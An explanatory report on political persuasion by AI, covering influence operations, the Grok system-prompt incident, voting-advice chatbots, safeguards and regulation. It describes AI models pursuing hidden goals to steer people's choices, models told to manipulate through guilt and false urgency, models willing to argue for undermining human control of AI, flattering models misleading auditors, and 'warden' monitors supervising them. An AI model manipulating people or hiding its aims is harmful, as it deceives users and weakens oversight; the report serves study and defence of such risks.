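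That explanation fits the low reply rates, but the election results add little support for it, partly because an AI-generated advertisement is a poor test of what the experiments measured. Deseret News (2026) describes a 40-second video in which the Republican senator John Cornyn appears to dance with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Ken Paxton, Cornyn's rival in the Republican primary, paid for it. AI made the pictures, but the video can't answer a viewer's objections, whereas the chatbots that beat a campaign advertisement in the experiments could. Disclaimers may also make AI advertisements less persuasive. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, voters in one study were significantly more distrustful of videos that carried an AI disclaimer.

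An effect of realistic size would also be too small to see in the results. If AI texting had gained Republicans 0.17 points everywhere, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by about 4.0 points instead of 4.2, and nobody could tell which had happened. Pollsters can be off by far more than 0.17 points just by misjudging who will vote or failing to reach certain kinds of people. A poll taken after the advertisements ran would already include some of the people they had persuaded, as Tadepalli partly allows.

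Comparing races doesn't help much either, because campaigns tend to spend where they expect a close result, some candidates are better than others, and both parties used AI. Parsi, for example, is a Democrat, and the Wisconsin texts supported the liberal candidate. For the same reasons, it would have been a mistake to credit AI if Republicans had beaten their polls by four points.

The results do count against very large effects. If AI had moved most voters ten points towards the party that used it more, somebody would probably have noticed. But a shift that large would have required nearly everyone to have a long conversation with a chatbot, which we already know didn't happen.

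Campaigns could get much better evidence by randomly assigning voters who answer their texts to either the persuasive chatbot or one that gives only polling places and opening hours, then surveying both groups. By a standard calculation, about 400 completed surveys in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Defend Our Courts had more than 10,000 replies. Randomising the whole list instead, to detect an average effect of 0.17 points, would take about 1.4 million surveys in each group, which is more people than the organisation texted.

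### State-linked influence operations

Governments and their contractors have also used chatbots to write propaganda. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned.

The first group posed as Americans and produced short comments and comic strips claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posted the material on X beside links to genuine news stories about electricity prices. OpenAI says the operation tried to exploit concerns that people already had, so much of the deception was about who the operators were. The second group produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy, and asked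 for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

Both groups used ChatGPT largely as an office tool. They had it write comments in bulk and edit reports to their superiors, and the first group also asked for code to automate logging in. This is very different from the experiments, in which a model answers one person's objections for ten minutes.

OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, published in 2020. It has six categories:

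1. The posts stay in one community on one platform.
2. They spread to several communities on one platform, or to several platforms but only one community on each.
3. They spread to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat them.
5. Celebrities or politicians amplify them.
6. They lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence.

OpenAI put the tariff operation in Category One because most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. It found no meaningful spread from the data-centre operation either. The company's first report of this kind, in 2024, covered five operations, and Tadepalli notes that none rated higher than two. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

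The scale measures how far material travels, not whether it changes minds. A chatbot that persuaded a thousand people in private messages might stay in Category One, but a forged document could reach Category Six by fooling one minister.

Operations that developers catch may also differ from those they miss. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), warns that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. The report also describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The wider Chinese effort emphasises open-weight models that operators run on their own computers, where no American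 company can monitor them. More careful operators would presumably do the same, so the published cases may be unusually clumsy. OpenAI also isn't a neutral observer of a campaign against data centres, although it had little reason to play down the campaign's success.

### The fake accounts defending chip exports

Tadepalli's other example is a network of sockpuppets, fake accounts that pose as independent people. The original investigation, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, identified more than 400 of them. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mostly to oppose the rules that limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia, the chipmaker that the accounts generally sided with, said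 it had only recently learned of them and had been unable to find out who was behind them.

The investigation gives good evidence that the accounts were coordinated. Six of them defended Nvidia's chief executive in nearly the same words, and X warned that the American locations of most of the accounts might be wrong. But people working from a script could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that AI wrote the posts.

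Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anybody's mind, which is plausible but only an impression. Some of them weren't really arguing. One answered a congressional committee's post with just "Peabrains". Even if the network failed completely, we would learn little from that about how well AI argues.

### Grok and South Africa

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's earnings. Some replies treated the claims as disputed, while others said Grok had instructions to accept them as real.

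xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a supplier gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said this broke its rules, and it promised to publish the prompts and review changes more strictly. It didn't name the person responsible.

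The episode shows that one person with the right access can put a political message into a very large number of conversations within hours, without retraining the model. It is not evidence that the message persuaded anyone. Users noticed almost at once because the replies were so out of place, and many soon mocked Grok. The stealth experiment on universal basic income used the same kind of instruction more discreetly, and its users were only slightly more likely than others to call the chatbot biased. So the Grok case is a poor guide to how quickly people would notice a subtler change, such as a chatbot omitting one policy's drawbacks from its answers.

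### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

Some voters choose to ask chatbots for political advice. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans use AI for election information. The article cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and 42% of those users searched for information with them, or about one adult in five. That figure covers all kinds of information, and elections made up only a very small share of the US conversations with Claude that Anthropic analysed.

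In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated several models' answers to election questions and found about half of them inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. Chatbots have since improved, but McQue found that they still got voting facts wrong just before the 2026 midterms, and CyberScoop reports that they are nowhere near reliable enough to be a voter's main source.

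How much this matters depends on what voters would do instead. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the stealth experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. He said he would have advised voters to use a search engine a year earlier, but chatbots were becoming more accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine.

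Chatbots also recommend candidates and parties. ChatGPT, Gemini and others tend to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to Phys.org's *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds*. Naming a party can be reasonable, for example when a resident wants free buses and only one party promises them. To find bias, researchers therefore have to check whether the recommendations fit users' stated priorities and whether the errors favour one side. Researchers at MIT are collecting the answers that different voters receive, but they told the *New York Times* that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

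These tests measure what chatbots answer, but voters may ignore the answers. Some experimental evidence suggests that good advice helps people learn. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to use a chatbot designed to give voting advice. The chatbot discussed the policies they cared about, and Sevi's team found large effects on knowledge. An ordinary chatbot that draws on whatever it finds online might not do as well.

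Candidates can also try to influence chatbots' answers by publishing material online. Velez thinks current chatbots probably favour more vocal candidates, because the chatbots draw on material from across the internet. A study covered in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots often cite YouTube clips of old interviews, and it advised campaigns to set out their positions on each issue online. A council candidate who published a detailed page on free buses might therefore shape what a chatbot tells residents, without texting any of them. But Hsu reports that answers can differ from one user to the next, so a candidate can't easily check what chatbots tell voters.

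## Risks, safeguards and rules

A persuasive AI system could do harm in several ways, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In tests of safeguards, telling people what an AI is trying to do has worked much better than telling them that it is an AI, but the main European rule for chatbots requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI.

### How persuasive AI could do harm

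Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests between campaigns could come to depend on access to powerful AI, so that the side with the weaker case wins. For example, a taxi firm campaigning against free buses might be able to afford the best model when the residents' group campaigning for them can't. In Hackenburg's experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The gap should be narrower when both sides have AI. In Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment, the best and worst of the four leading models were less than four percentage points apart. A rich campaign might gain more by paying to reach more people with its chatbot than by paying for a better model.

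The company behind a popular chatbot decides what the chatbot will argue for, refuse or leave out, and a single instruction can reach every user, as the Grok episode showed. Velez and colleagues conclude in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators could police this more easily and customers would resent it. That conclusion fits the passing remarks they tested, but it fits less well with slanted answers to users' own questions, which moved opinions further in the team's earlier test.

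Models can also make false claims faster than people can check them. Ten thousand conversations like the most persuasive ones in the 2025 *Science* study would contain about 225,000 claims, about 67,500 of them wrong. If a fact-checker needed ten minutes for each claim, checking them all would take about twenty years of full-time work. Software can check claims much faster, but it may not catch true statements that together give a false impression.

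Fraudsters often have to win a victim's trust over weeks of messages, which limits how many people they can target at once. AI could remove that limit. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that scam groups have used ChatGPT, mostly as one tool within larger operations, but it doesn't show how much more money ChatGPT brings them. Some experimental evidence suggests that people are open to persuasion about money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro had more influence, relative to written information, on how people divided a hypothetical sum between two invented funds than on their views about policy or health supplements.

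An AI can sometimes do harm by persuading just one person. A council officer who asks a model to compare bids for a bus contract may not notice that its comparison favours one bidder, and an engineer who supervises an AI may rely on the AI's own account of what it did. Most of the evidence on this risk comes from tests on substitutes for such professionals. Suttle and Lillis found that AI judges were persuadable but didn't test human judges. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers from a model trained to please them, but they had limited time and were not professional auditors.

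### The case for cheap advocacy

The low cost that worries critics also helps people who could never afford a campaign consultant. A residents' group can ask a chatbot in one evening for the best objections to its plan, a reply to each and a leaflet in four languages. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model raised far more than professional canvassers, whom few small charities could afford to hire at £140 an hour.

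People may also become better informed. Conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with effects lasting months, and young voters learned a good deal from Sevi's voting-advice chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that governments and other institutions could use chatbots to inform people about major social problems and build support for addressing them.

But the chatbots in the conspiracy and voting studies had instructions to correct or inform people, and a campaign's chatbot may not. A resident who talks only to the taxi firm's chatbot hears one side, no matter how good the other side's chatbot is. A group with no mailing list still has to find people who want to talk to its chatbot.

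### A second AI that watches the conversation

One possible safeguard is an AI "warden" that reads a person's conversation with another AI and privately warns them if it detects manipulation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 people in *LLM Wardens*. After each message from the other AI, the warden either sent the user a short note or stayed silent before the user replied. The warden couldn't block messages or see the other AI's private reasoning.

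Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high broker fees. People made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was largest for investment (45 percentage points) and smallest for hiring (19 points), where it could have been due to chance. Some people would have made that choice without any persuasion, so the 65.4% overstates the AI's influence, but the comparison between people with and without a warden still holds.

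The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If a share *x* of conversations is manipulative, and we count every decision equally, the warden does more good than harm when

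35.0 × *x* > 8.6 × (1 − *x*),

which means when *x* is above about 0.20. A warden that ran all the time would have to face manipulation in one conversation in five to break even. This is a rough figure, because some mistakes matter much more than others. In the file-access task, for example, the people who turned down an honest request usually offered narrower access instead, which did little harm.

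Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a model played the user. Wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Wardens no more capable than the simulated user did nearly as well as wardens as capable as the manipulator, which is encouraging for the prospect of supervising a powerful AI with a weaker one. In a separate comparison, the manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so these results are more useful for designing wardens than for predicting how well they will work.

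People would also have to trust whoever supplies the warden. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would have little reason to supply a warden that pointed out the slant.

### Labels and warnings

Labels are a simpler safeguard. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the message came from an expert AI model and others that it came from a human policy expert, and they told the rest nothing about the author.

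Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warnings on 3,208 Americans who were about to talk to a persuasive model. The general warning explained that AI models can have motives other than giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second of two experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would take.

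The table shows how these notices, and the two that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, changed the AI's effect on a 100-point scale.

| What people saw | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|
| AI label on a written message | +0.1 points |
| AI label in a chat | +0.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | −6.8 points |
| General warning, housing policy | −1.8 points |
| General warning, 15 political topics | −3.2 points |
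| General warning plus the side the AI would take | −3.5 points |

The labels had no detectable effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, they added little information, because 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without one. That can't fully explain the result, since only 31% of the readers who saw no label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment thought an AI had written the message, and a label still made no difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes several experiments in which people rated messages less favourably when they were labelled as coming from AI. Perhaps people rate a message lower because an AI wrote it but still accept its reasons.

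Warnings about the AI's motives worked better, though it is hard to say by how much. Orchinik and Rand put the average reduction in persuasion at 48%. But their combined estimate is a reduction of 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations presumably weight the experiments differently. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

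In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more, and the chatbot's estimated effect was smaller on all 60 policy issues. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose them. The protection may weaken as people get used to disclosures, and a campaign could lie about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

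A warning could also make people dismiss accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they didn't test conversations that correct false beliefs. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a more selective effect from a longer exercise in which people acted as a model in training. Afterwards they resisted potentially manipulative persuasion more but viewed ethical AI recommendations more favourably.

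### Refusals

Developers can also train a model to refuse to argue for harmful claims or acts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models refuse, using 600 statements that ranged from harmless opinions to incitement to violence. One model is asked to persuade a second, which plays a person who rejects the statement, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion, whether or not it would work. Many models that always refused to help with a crime directly were willing to persuade someone else to commit it.

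Some newer models do better. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always tried, although a higher reasoning setting lowered its rate of attempts from about 90% to about 25%. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. In a small replication, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time.

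An AI model's refusals mainly protect people from the most extreme requests. They do little to stop it from writing a misleading argument for an ordinary policy, where an instruction to be accurate might help more. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

### How developers test for persuasion

In OpenAI's best-known persuasion test, its models replied to posts from ChangeMyView, and people rated how persuasive these replies were compared with human ones. The score, which OpenAI calls a percentile, is the probability that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human one. OpenAI's safety report for its o1 model placed o1 and three other models between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and set the threshold for superhuman performance at the 95th.

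This score measures how often a model beats forum users, but not by how much. Two models could both win 95 pairings out of 100 even if one was far more persuasive than the other. Like other readers' ratings, the score also doesn't measure whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

In December 2023 the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking severe risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI later rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the framework now prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. OpenAI said it would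 instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision was a mistake, given the growing persuasive power of LLMs. A safety researcher thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical or biological weapon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that tracking persuasion was one of the best features of the original framework, which similar frameworks at other companies lacked. The new criteria seem to suit sudden disasters better than a slow change in public opinion, which could also be severe.

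European rules have since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian requirements, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines capability levels for the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring suits influence operations because the harm they do depends partly on their reach, which a test before release can't measure. But it doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers, and a company that watches its users for misuse may not notice a slant in its own chatbot.

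Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm.

Akbulut and colleagues report experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. One group read one-sided information cards, while two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same hidden goal in both. With one group, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and with the other it was told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

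On public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was not. Yet the model told to manipulate was often no better at changing what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes, though they may not have caused them. A developer will therefore learn little about how well manipulative messages work by counting them. The results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict the results in another.

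Small samples can make such tests too reassuring. Kowal and colleagues point out that Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro found that the model made more attempts at manipulation than earlier models, but found no evidence that these attempts were more effective. The odds of belief change had roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, but there were too few data points to rule out chance.

Other tests have no human participants. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to talk another into donating money, which *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests may overstate how easily people would give. Anthropic tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign, such as one to discourage people from voting, on a simulated social media platform. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that test, the platform has moderators and opponents who push back, and to measure the model's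 ability, Anthropic uses a version with fewer safeguards. Unlike conversation experiments, this test includes the problem of reaching an audience, although the audience is simulated.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only to practices that cause significant harm or are likely to. It would probably cover a chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of their savings, but almost certainly not one that persuades a resident to support free buses, even if it hid its purpose.

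Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based their label on this rule, but a chatbot can comply with it and still conceal its goal. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots.

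The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to assess harmful manipulation, such as large-scale interference in elections, as a systemic risk. The code addresses what a model makes possible on a large scale, so it barely covers an individual campaign that tries to persuade people with arguments.

In the United States, most rules on AI in political messages come from the states, and they mainly target realistic fake images, audio and video rather than written arguments. A California law in force since 2019 comes closer to covering written arguments. It prohibits using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about its artificial identity. A bot that discloses that it is a bot complies, regardless of who pays for it or what it leaves out. Gallegos and colleagues mention two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 that would have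 required labels on AI-generated content nationwide.

### The free-speech objection

Laws that went further would have to restrict arguments because of their effect on listeners, and American courts are wary of that. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting. In 2012 it ruled that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. It is less clear how far these protections extend to text that no person wrote.

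A rule against manipulative arguments would also be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide which arguments are manipulative. Researchers disagree about that, and the officials who decide may have a stake in the dispute. For example, a council that wanted to keep charging fares could accuse a residents' chatbot of manipulation. A limit on persuasiveness itself would be worse, because it would restrict accurate arguments along with false ones.

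Disclosure rules are easier to defend, since they leave everyone free to make their case, and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement for political advertisements to name their sponsors. But disclosure can hurt honest campaigns too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it reduced the persuasive effect of a chatbot instructed to use facts and evidence, and it increased support for penalising the campaign behind it. A residents' group with a good case would face the same effects if it disclosed its chatbot's purpose, while a rival that lied about its own would avoid them unless somebody checked.
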